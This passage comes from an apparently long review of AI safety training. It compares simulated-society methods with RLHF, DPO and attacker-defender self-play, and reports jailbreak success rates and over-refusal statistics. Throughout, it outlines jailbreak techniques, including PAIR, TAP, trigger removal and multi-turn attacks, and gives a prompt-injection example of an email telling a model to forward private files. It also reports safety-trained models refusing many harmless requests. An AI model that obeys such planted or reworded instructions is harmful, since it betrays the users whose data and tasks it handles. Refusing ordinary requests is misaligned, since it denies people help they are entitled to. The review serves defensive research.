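The explanations may also combine. For example, a society might help weak agents that need one another's corrections but add nothing when GPT-4 plays the agents. Testing this would require training 16 models, one for each combination of interaction, teacher, prompt format and amount of data. Stable Alignment took ten hours to train on eight graphics processors, so all 16 would take about a week on the same machine, not counting data generation.

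## Were the RLHF baselines and the attack tests strong enough?

The experiment just described would show what a society adds to a single teacher, but not whether either of them beats RLHF. Testing that would require an RLHF model trained about as well as the method allows, and attacks hard enough to reveal differences between the models. The published comparisons have neither. Researchers have also made models much more resistant by adding jailbreaks to ordinary preference training, without simulating any society.

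### What stood in for RLHF

In the Stable Alignment experiments, Liu and colleagues used TRLX as the RLHF baseline and trained it on Sandbox data, with the same model size as for their own method. This is the best controlled of the comparisons. It shows that Stable Alignment used that data better than this run of TRLX did, but it doesn't show how well RLHF would perform with human preferences or more careful tuning.

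The TRLX run seems to have gone badly. The TRLX model scored only 0.20 points higher than Alpaca on ordinary questions, while plain SFT on the society's good answers added 0.82 points. Liu and colleagues also tracked both methods during training with TRLX's own reward model, and Stable Alignment reached higher rewards in fewer steps. They present this as evidence of efficiency, but it also casts doubt on the baseline. TRLX was trained to raise that reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting model, yet Stable Alignment raised it faster even though it didn't use the reward model in training.

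Liu and colleagues suggest that methods with a reward model did worse because the reward model may misrepresent what people want, or because training against it may be unstable. If misrepresentation were the main problem, TRLX should have received high ratings from the reward model and low ratings from people. It trailed on both, which fits unstable or unfinished training better, and more tuning might have fixed that. Liu and colleagues tried several penalty weights and numbers of low-rated answers per batch for their own method, but they describe no similar search for TRLX.

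In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, the trained baselines closest to RLHF were RLAIF and the DPO-trained version of RLCD. Comparing against them can show whether simulated scenes are a better source of training data than AI preferences, which matters to anyone who can't afford human labels. But RLHF might do well even where DPO does poorly, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF scores new answers as the model changes.

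The remaining RLHF baselines were finished products such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which better show what RLHF can do with serious effort. The MATRIX paper reports that OpenAI spent over six months using RLHF to improve GPT-4 before releasing it. But the training of these products is undisclosed, and they also have to meet other demands. For example, a company may want short refusals even if judges prefer long ones. GPT-4's loss to MATRIX in the volunteers' ratings therefore doesn't show that RLHF can't produce a safer model.

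### What is left to gain on a well-trained model?

Developers today rarely start from a model as raw as LLaMA 7B, so they would want to know whether simulated-society training adds anything to a model that already behaves well. Liu and colleagues come closest to answering this in their experiments with Google's PaLM 2.

| Model and test | Before Stable Alignment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bison, ordinary questions (HH) | 6.21 | 7.49 |
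| Bison, HH-A | 4.34 | 8.39 |
| Bison, TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Unicorn, ordinary questions (HH) | 7.33 | 7.55 |
| Unicorn, HH-A | 8.31 | 8.44 |
| Unicorn, TruthfulQA | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Bison, the smaller model, gained 4.05 points on HH-A, and Unicorn gained 0.13. If the spreads Liu and colleagues report are standard deviations, Unicorn's gain has a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true gain of 0.13 would take about 1,800 questions instead of 200, or somewhat fewer if the researchers compared the two versions question by question.

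So there is no good evidence that Stable Alignment made Unicorn more robust, and these results give a developer with a model like Unicorn little reason to build a simulated society.

A harder test can reveal room for improvement in well-trained models. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) gave further preference training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. The model's average attack success rate on 20 kinds of reworded harmful request fell from 7.2% to 2.9%. Much of the original weakness was in translated requests, where the rate fell from 21.4% to 9.1%. HH-A's 200 questions are all in English, so they would not have revealed that weakness.

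### Preference training with attacks in the data

Stable Alignment was trained on thousands of prompts that included a bad answer, so a fair comparison would use a preference-trained model that was also trained on attacks. Several groups have since trained such models.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, collected 2,949 harmful requests and combined them with 20 jailbreak styles to make 61,830 prompts. They tested these on four Llama and Qwen models that had already been through alignment training, and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer. They turned each prompt into a preference pair for DPO, with the model's own unsafe answer as rejected and a safe answer from an unrelated model as preferred.

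They then tested the models on topics and attack styles kept out of training. The training prompts covered topics such as violent crime and hate, and used 11 attack styles, including requests in the past tense or disguised as technical reports. The test prompts covered topics such as illegal weapons and fraud, and used nine other attack styles. Variants of one attack, ReNeLLM, appeared in both sets, so the separation wasn't quite complete. Still, the test styles included those that had worked best on the original models, so this was a much stricter check of generalisation than HH-A.

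DPO training reduced attack success rates by 10% to 30%, with most of the gain coming from the first 2,000 examples. It cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. The number of examples mattered more than the variety of attacks, and the model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The same training can therefore look strong or weak depending on the model, which is a reason to distrust conclusions about RLHF drawn from a single 7-billion-parameter baseline.

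Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how many training examples of an attack a model needs to learn to resist it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, and varied how many of the harmful prompts used each attack. They then tried the same attacks on 60 new requests. The table shows how often the attacks got past the model.

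| Attack | No examples | 10 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (hides the request in another task) | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flip (reverses the text) | 78% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| PAIR (another model keeps revising the prompt) | 82% | 75% | 17% | 5% |
| Trigger removal (avoids words that set off refusals) | 77% | 78% | 52% | 30% |

Ten examples stopped an attack with a recognisable format, but 160 didn't stop one that removes the signs the model has learned to recognise. Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training partly teaches models spurious cues, such as phrases common in jailbreaks. When they suppressed one component of the model's internal activity, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but could still handle other attacks. The requests in this test were new but the attack types weren't, so the falling rates show learned resistance to particular attacks more than general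 robustness.

Pan and colleagues also trained the model with DPO, but it learned more slowly than with supervised training. After 160 examples, trigger removal with DPO still had an average harmfulness score of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 with supervised training. But the DPO model kept a score of 0.98 on harmless requests, while the supervised model's score fell from 0.96 to 0.88. The supervised model would therefore have seemed better if only harmful requests had been tested.

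### Changing the objective

More attack examples aren't the only way to strengthen preference training. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the usual RLHF objective has a flaw. Its penalty term keeps the model close to its starting point π_ref, but for a harmful prompt the starting model may itself give harmful answers. The penalty then protects the very behaviour that training should remove. They propose to maximise

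E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_safe) )

x_safe is the same as x for harmless prompts, and adds an instruction to follow ethical standards for harmful ones. The model being trained still sees the original prompt, but the penalty now keeps it close to the more careful answers the starting model gives with that instruction.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the reward model scores a refusal two points higher. With β = 1, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the weight of refusals by e², or about 7.4, and still gives the harmful answer about 17% of the time. If the added instruction lowers the starting model's rate to 20%, the best policy under the new objective gives the harmful answer only about 3% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

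Su and colleagues tested a DPO version of this idea on a public preference dataset. Across 11 kinds of attack on the HarmBench benchmark, the average success rate was 44.5% for the SFT model, 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. On 100 AdvBench requests, the rates were 40.1%, 28.4% and 20.9%. The modified version was rated only slightly lower for general usefulness, at 6.6 compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO.

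The modified version did better, but it still failed more than a third of the time on HarmBench. Ordinary DPO on general preference data barely helped there, so Liu and colleagues were right that preference training can leave a model vulnerable to jailbreaks. How vulnerable it is depends on both the objective and the data, and the RLHF baselines could have used better versions of both.

Hu and colleagues report far lower rates. Their method first trains a model to reason about why a request is harmful, then trains it on preference pairs built from the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak. It splits each answer into its reasoning and its final response, and gives more weight in the DPO loss to the part that differs more in harmfulness between the two answers in a pair. If the difference is 0.2 for the reasoning and 0.6 for the response, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. They added this weighting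 because the reasoning and the response didn't match in about 15% of failures, for example when sound reasoning led to an unsafe response.

The test was SorryBench, which rewords harmful requests in 20 fixed ways, using slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

| Base model | Untrained | Safety SFT | SFT, then standard DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
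| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

The new method did best, but the results for standard DPO are more relevant to the debate about RLHF. Standard DPO cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 39% to 1% using training pairs from BeaverTails, an ordinary safety dataset, instead of WildJailbreak, so the 20 rewordings may not be very hard to resist. Even before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of the requests in ciphers and other encodings, probably because it couldn't read them.

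These studies show that a few thousand preference pairs can make a model much harder to attack, and training in a simulated society would have to improve on that. They don't settle whether RLHF is better than such training, because they mostly used DPO, often with AI-written answers, and none of them tested Stable Alignment or MATRIX.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

SorryBench and HH-A are fixed tests that give every model the same prewritten attack prompts. An adaptive attacker changes the prompt based on how a particular model responds. If the model refuses to explain how to rob a bank, the attacker might ask for the explanation as a film scene, notice that the word "rob" triggers a refusal, and remove it.

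Fixed tests take few resources to run, are easy to repeat, and give every model the same prompts. But a model can pass by handling just those prompts, and an attacker can look for others.

Su and colleagues' results on the 100 AdvBench requests show how much difference this can make. PAIR and TAP are automated attacks that revise their prompts based on the target model's answers.

| How the request was made | SFT | Ordinary DPO | Modified DPO |
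|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| In jailbreaks written by people | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| With PAIR | 65% | 50% | 41% |
| With TAP | 78% | 61% | 53% |

The model trained with ordinary DPO never complied with a direct request, but the TAP jailbreak attack succeeded on 61% of the same requests. For AdvBench, the MATRIX researchers used only direct requests, so a model could score perfectly on that part of their evaluation and still be easy to jailbreak.

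The same goes for HH-A. Its bad answers came from an existing dataset, and nobody selected them for their effect on a particular model. An adaptive version might try 50 different bad answers to each question, keep the one that Stable Alignment's model is most likely to follow, and build the next 50 from it. It is unknown how the model would have done on such a test.

Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly broke defences that had withstood fixed attacks, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) report.

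This means that a society-trained model's lead on a fixed test may vanish, or even reverse, once someone attacks both it and the RLHF model in earnest. Both might fail, so it doesn't follow that the society-trained model is worse. In a fair adaptive comparison, researchers would search for attacks on each model separately, with the same number of tries. If they found the prompts by attacking the RLHF model and then reused them on the society-trained one, the society-trained model would have an unfair advantage. The attacker should also be new to both models, so if either trained alongside an attacker, the test should use a different one.

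### Who judges the answers

The HH-A raters gave each answer a single alignment score, which mixes safety with honesty and helpfulness, much as GPT-4's main verdicts on MATRIX did. Readers can't tell from the average of 8.23 how many of the 200 answers would have helped someone do harm.

Asking only whether an answer is harmful avoids this, but judges still disagree. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked their automatic judge, Llama Guard, against five of the paper's authors on 1,000 requests. Excluding cases a person marked as uncertain, the judge agreed with people 78% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 75% of the time. A model judge may be about as good as a person here, but neither is precise enough to support fine distinctions.

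Judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. When Hu and colleagues reworded GPT-4o's scoring instructions, the new scores had a correlation with the original ones of 0.91 for final responses but only 0.67 for complete answers with their reasoning. They consider this consistent enough, but at 0.67, one set of scores accounts for less than half of the variation in the other.

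The results also depend on how attack success is measured. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, when the model was trained without attack examples, Flip got past it 78% of the time but scored zero for harmfulness because the model couldn't understand reversed text. A more capable model might understand the request and answer it.

### Small tests and needless refusals

The main tests used 200 questions for Stable Alignment and 100 prompts per dataset for MATRIX. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two models can differ by 10 points through luck. Small tests are even less informative about rare failures. If no attack succeeds in 100 tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 30,000 harmful answers for every million harmful requests a chatbot receives. With 200 tries, it could be as high as about 1.5%.

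Neither the Stable Alignment paper nor the MATRIX paper reports how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. Safety training can make such refusals common. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on close to 4,000 examples, it became the safest of their models, but it also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained on 50,000 examples, refused about 35% of such requests and 70% of an especially tricky subset. The large Qwen model's refusal rate hardly changed, so safety training doesn't inevitably cause over-refusal.

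It isn't clear how best to keep safety training from making a model refuse harmless prompts. Pan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and their DPO model kept answering the harmless ones. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe data into this kind of training.

General knowledge tests can entirely miss that a model has become too quick to refuse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did as well as before on multiple-choice questions but much worse when it had to write out its answers. Stable Alignment's steady score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is therefore weak evidence that its model didn't have this problem.

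Liu and colleagues could have improved HH-A by adding a good answer, instead of a bad one, to half of the questions. To do well, a model would then have to judge each answer, building on the good ones and rejecting the bad ones. A model that had learned to object to whatever came at the end of the prompt would do well on the original test but badly on this one.

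## Does training against an adapting opponent make models more robust?

An attacker who changes prompts in response to a model's answers is a hard test, and can also be good to train against. In self-play safety training, a language model trains against an opponent that keeps looking for its current weaknesses. Stable Alignment instead trained its model on finished records of other agents' conversations.

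Experiments suggest that an opponent is more useful if it keeps learning. But nearly all of these experiments start from models that had already undergone alignment training, so they provide little evidence on whether self-play could replace RLHF.

### The game between attacker and defender

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe Self-RedTeam, a system they first released in 2025. One model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites half of these requests to mislead the defender while keeping their purpose, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The defender sees only the final prompt and answers it.

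A judge model, WildGuard, then classifies whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model using the results from both roles, so the attacker and the defender both change before the next round.

The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

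| What the defender does | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful prompt | +2 | −2 |
| Gives harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Answers a harmless prompt properly | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses a harmless prompt | 0 | 0 |

The harmless prompts are there to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and its objective is

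min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's policies, y_A is the attacker's prompt, y_D is the defender's answer, and r is the judge's score. In practice, training is not exactly zero-sum, because both roles also earn rewards for following a set format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the purpose of the request.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, which scores the defender −1. The attacker could use that prompt every time, so the defender's average score at equilibrium would be at most −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

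Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that this guarantees safety only on average. A defender that answers a prompt well 95% of the time (scoring 1) and harmfully 5% of the time (scoring −1) averages 0.9. An attacker with better prompts would ignore this one, even though it sometimes draws a harmful answer. Their theorem rules out such cases by requiring the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses. No training run can check that, and neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Both theorems also define a safe answer as one the judge scores as safe.

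### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. All four had already been through RLHF. The researchers also trained a copy of Llama with its safety training removed. The table gives percentages before and after Self-RedTeam for four of the five models. Lower is better except in the last row.

| Single-turn test | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Llama without safety training |
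|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 99.1 → 24.0 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 16.9 → 8.0 | 23.7 → 9.4 | 47.8 → 13.8 |
| Attack success, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 39.0 → 22.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 54.0 → 23.9 | 93.7 → 39.6 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 65.4 → 22.1 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

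These are substantial improvements for models that were still vulnerable to attack after RLHF. But the test prompts are fixed, and the training requests came from another part of the same dataset, WildJailbreak.

Self-RedTeam also helped against adaptive attackers. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell from 88% to 62% on the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the middle one, and from 76% to 66% on the largest.

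X-Teaming attacked each model with only 50 harmful goals, so the middle model's improvement amounts to four goals and could be luck. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may be why it helps less in longer conversations.

Training did not reduce general knowledge, and the largest Qwen model scored 78.9% on MMLU both before and after. However, all four RLHF-trained models got worse at following precise instructions, such as a word limit. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the share of prompts on which a model met every instruction fell from 80.4% to 74.3% for the largest Qwen and from 77.3% to 69.3% for Llama. Defenders trained without an opponent declined about as much, so the decline seems to come from this kind of safety training in general.

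### What the 17.33% figure means

To find out what co-training adds, Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained a defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. They report that Self-RedTeam achieved "an additional 17.33% improvement in safety robustness". This is a relative change, not a difference in percentage points. It matches the average relative change over 11 tests of the largest Qwen model, six of which measure attack success:

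| Attack success, Qwen 14B | Defender trained alone | Co-trained | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 0.3% | 0.0% | −100% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 12.2% | 8.0% | −34% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 50.5% | 37.2% | −26% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 8.4% | 6.4% | −24% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | −9% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 10.4% | 10.6% | +2% |

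The other five tests changed by less than 2%. More than half of the 17.33% therefore comes from one test, where the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero. The average improvement over the 11 tests is about 1.6 percentage points.

The same calculation gives an improvement of 0.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a decline of 0.5% for the RLHF-trained Llama. Co-training improved all five models on the adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but results on HarmBench and the "Do Anything Now" prompts were mixed.

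These figures are for models that also trained on ordinary conversations, to keep them good at chatting. Without this training, co-training had a larger advantage. It reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 51.4% to 27.2% for the largest Qwen and from 59.4% to 31.8% for the middle one. But without the ordinary conversations, both the co-trained models and the defenders trained alone became much worse at chatting, and the co-trained ones refused more harmless requests. So some of the advantage may depend on a trade-off that a developer wouldn't accept.

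Another weakness is that the co-trained model may have done better because it saw jailbreaks at all, or because it saw more examples, rather than because its opponent adapted. The paper describes the baseline as training against a static attacker, but its account of the data suggests that the baseline defender saw only plain requests, which no attacker had rewritten. Co-training also used about 50% more samples. As with the comparison between a society and a single teacher, a fair test would have to match everything except the factor being tested.

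### Opponents that learn and opponents that don't

A fairer baseline is a defender that trains against a fixed attacker. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called APL. APL starts from Anthropic's preference dataset, in which people chose between two answers to each prompt. An attacker writes eight more harmful versions of each prompt, and the defender trains with DPO on the most effective one, paired with the original two answers.

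APL needs no judge model during training. It scores a rewritten prompt x′ by how much it shifts the defender towards the answer people rejected:

R(x′) = log( π_def(bad | x′) / π_def(good | x′) ) − α · log( π_ref(bad | x′) / π_ref(good | x′) )

If the prompt makes the defender twice as likely to give the bad answer as the good one, the first term is about 0.69. The second term subtracts part of the weakness the original model shows on the same prompt. The attacker then also trains with DPO to prefer its most effective version to its least effective one.

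The table gives results for Mistral-7B. In the third row the attacker never changes, and in the fourth it learns along with the defender.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Rewritten requests | GCG | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 32.5% | 33.0% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| APL, fixed attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
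| APL, learning attacker | 11.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Training against the fixed attacker made the model little more robust than ordinary DPO did, but training against the learning attacker made it much more robust. This is good evidence that adaptation itself helps, because both versions of APL use the same preference data and the same number of training rounds. However, the model trained against the learning attacker also refused twice as many harmless requests as the original model, so part of its robustness may come from refusing more requests of any kind.

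The gains were smaller on Llama-3-8B, which was already much safer. The success rate of GCG fell from 16.3% to 13.8%, and training against a fixed attacker worked equally well. Stable Alignment likewise had less room to improve Unicorn, which was already well trained.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model mostly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a model summarising someone's inbox might find an email with an instruction to forward private files. The attacker earns a reward when the defender follows the planted instruction, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

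A controlled experiment compared three opponents for training a smaller GPT-5-series model to resist attacks. The first was a fixed language model instructed to attack, the second was a fixed model that could also test its attacks on the defender before submitting one, and the third kept learning throughout training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against attacks held out of training.

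The second attacker could adjust each attack to the defender's answers, but it didn't learn from one task to the next. The comparison therefore suggests that an opponent that learns throughout training provides an additional benefit. The experiment tested whether models obey a developer's instructions when a later message contradicts them, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks would give the same result.

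### Forgetting and variety

A defender trained against a learning attacker may forget how to handle a tactic once the attacker stops using it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* with Safety Self-Play, which stores failures and revisits them during training.

One model again plays both attacker and defender. An outside judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe alternative, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1.

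When either role's reward falls below 0.5, the system stores the case. If the attacker failed, it stores the harmful goal, and if the defender failed, it stores the prompt. Each stored case then has a priority:

priority = (1 − r) + √2 · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

Here r is the latest reward on the case, n is how often the system has replayed it, and N is the number of cases in the pool. The first term gives priority to cases where the latest reward is low, and the second to cases the system has rarely replayed. Once the reward on a case reaches 0.5, the case leaves the pool.

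The pools settled at about 80 cases each. At that size, the second term is about 2.96 for a case with no replays and 2.09 after one replay, while the first term can differ by at most 0.5 between stored cases. The system therefore replays every new case once before it replays any a second time, and how badly a case is going affects the choice only after that.

| Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B | No defence | Self-play without replay | Full Safety Self-Play |
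|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85.2% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| PAIR | 80.4% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| TAP | 75.1% | 5.2% | 1.4% |

Self-play without replay removed most of the failures, and adding replay cut the remaining ones by about half or more. Choosing stored cases by priority helped less consistently. On Mistral, choosing them at random worked slightly better against all three of these attacks.

These success rates are far lower than Self-RedTeam's, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. PAIR succeeded against the untrained Qwen 7B 80.4% of the time in the Safety Self-Play tests and only 30.5% in the Self-RedTeam tests, so the attack or the judging must have differed considerably. Safety Self-Play also measured success on the same 1-to-5 scale it used for training rewards. It included no fixed attacker, so its results can't show how much the opponent's adaptation contributed.

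The training goals in Safety Self-Play were all harmful, so a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of harmless requests on OR-Bench, a test of overcaution. Other defences refused more, but the paper gives no figure for the original model. Qwen's MMLU score also fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, a much larger loss than Self-RedTeam caused.

Attackers can also become repetitive. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. Wallace and colleagues found that training against a single defender could still produce repetitive attacks even when that defender was learning too. Using several defenders with different strengths led the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders,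 attacks that worked on one often failed on another. This should give a defender more varied practice, but they don't report how robust a defender became with one training partner compared with several.

### Should one model play both sides?

Using a single model as both attacker and defender saves memory and lets the model search for its own blind spots. But Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the two roles require conflicting changes to the same parameters, and that a model able to write attacks on request is unsafe by definition. Liu, Jiang and colleagues partly concede the second point, since they recommend extra safeguards for anyone who releases a model trained with their method.

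Some evidence suggests that the attacker and defender roles interfere when one model plays both. Llama refused to play the attacker in about 25% of sampled cases, while the Qwen models almost never refused. In Safety Self-Play, however, splitting the roles between two models weakened the defence, raising PAIR's success rate against Qwen from 2.4% to 6.9%. Whether one model or two works better may depend on the starting model and the rewards.

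Paulus and colleagues also object to the zero-sum reward because an attacker can do well under it by making the defender write gibberish. In Self-RedTeam, gibberish in response to a harmful prompt counts as harmless but not as a refusal. With both amounts set to 1, the defender gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get for refusing, and the attacker gets 0 instead of −2.

Their alternative rewards the attacker when the defender gives real help with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge compares two answers at a time, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them accurately. They report that the resulting defender withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models did.

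### Recorded and live interaction

Training methods differ in which parts of an exchange respond to the model as it changes.

| Method | Prompts in training | Answers the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment | Fixed | Other agents' recorded answers |
| RLHF | Usually fixed | Its own current answers |
| APL | Written by a learning attacker | Fixed pairs of better and worse answers |
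| Self-RedTeam, Safety Self-Play | Written by a learning attacker | Its own current answers |

Suppose that, halfway through training, a model stops giving harmful advice when asked directly but still gives it to someone who claims to be a safety inspector. Stable Alignment and RLHF can correct this only if their training data includes a similar case. An attacker that learns during training is rewarded for finding the weakness and using it until the model improves.

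This supports a modified version of the argument for simulated societies, in which interaction can make a model more robust when the partner responds to that particular model. APL suggests that changing the prompts is enough to help, even when the answers were recorded earlier. A future version of Sandbox could let the model in training join the society, so that its neighbours criticise its latest answers.

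Some models may not need an opponent that adapts to them during training, though. OpenAI used attacks generated by GPT-Red to train a later model, GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had learned by attacking earlier models, and Wallace and colleagues don't describe it as continuing to learn from GPT-5.6. If it didn't, GPT-5.6 benefited from the attacks of an opponent that had adapted only to other models.

GPT-5.6 still did well against attacks it had not trained on. It trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and was tested on the stronger half. Its training also excluded whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software, so that these could be used for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks in unfamiliar scenarios and could try them out first, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

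GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, however, so GPT-Red was hardly a new opponent. A set of prompt injections that people wrote for a 2025 competition is a better test of generalisation. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, although a grading error initially made one attack look successful. But people had written those attacks for older models, and the attacks were not adapted to GPT-5.6 during the test.

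GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in ways besides its exposure to GPT-Red. Most of this evidence concerns planted instructions, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, the kind of attack Stable Alignment was meant to resist.

### A contest whose judge defines safety

Self-play involves interaction, but it hardly amounts to a society. The attacker and defender have opposite goals, and neither has to negotiate, explain itself or consider a third person. If asked about the noisy neighbour, a defender could suggest a friendly chat or curtly recommend calling the police. Self-RedTeam would reward both answers equally, because neither is harmful or a refusal. Any social norms the model learns come from its earlier training or from the judge's definition of harm.

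The judge can also limit what the two sides explore. If it misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so the defender gets no practice in avoiding it. If it labels some harmless answers as harmful, the attacker is rewarded for eliciting those answers, and the defender learns to refuse questions it should answer.

To check whether their model had merely learned to satisfy WildGuard, Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. It did as well or slightly better when WildGuard scored the tests. The adaptive attack tests used judges other than these two. The gains are therefore unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks, but the judges may all miss the same kinds of harm if their developers defined harm in similar ways.

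### Does self-play replace RLHF?

These studies mostly add self-play to RLHF. Self-RedTeam started from four RLHF-trained models and penalised them for moving too far from their original behaviour. Safety Self-Play mainly used instruction-tuned chatbots. APL is itself preference training on human choices, with an attacker supplying harder prompts. OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the ordinary reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6.

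The closest thing to a test of whether self-play can replace RLHF is Self-RedTeam's experiment on a copy of Llama whose refusals had been removed. Self-play reduced the copy's harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests from 74.7% to 4.8%, so it can restore refusals that a model has lost. But the copy had been through RLHF before it lost its refusals, and it probably kept much of what it had learned about being helpful.

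It also ended up worse than the ordinary Llama did after the same self-play. Adversarial HarmBench prompts succeeded against it 22.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the ordinary version, and it answered 80.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6%. Llama's earlier safety training still helped it resist attacks and recognise harmless requests.

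## Does behaviour learned in simulation hold when incentives or situations change?

A model trained in a simulated society learns whatever the society's members reward. Sandbox's observers rated answers for alignment and engagement, but a company that wants sales could simulate shoppers instead and train a model on what they choose to buy.

### Training on a simulated audience's approval

El and Zou ran this kind of experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*, with simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Each audience had 20 members with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini. A model received a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages about it, with instructions to be truthful. The audience members read both messages, wrote down their thoughts, and chose one. For each type of audience, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training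 and another 1,024 for testing.

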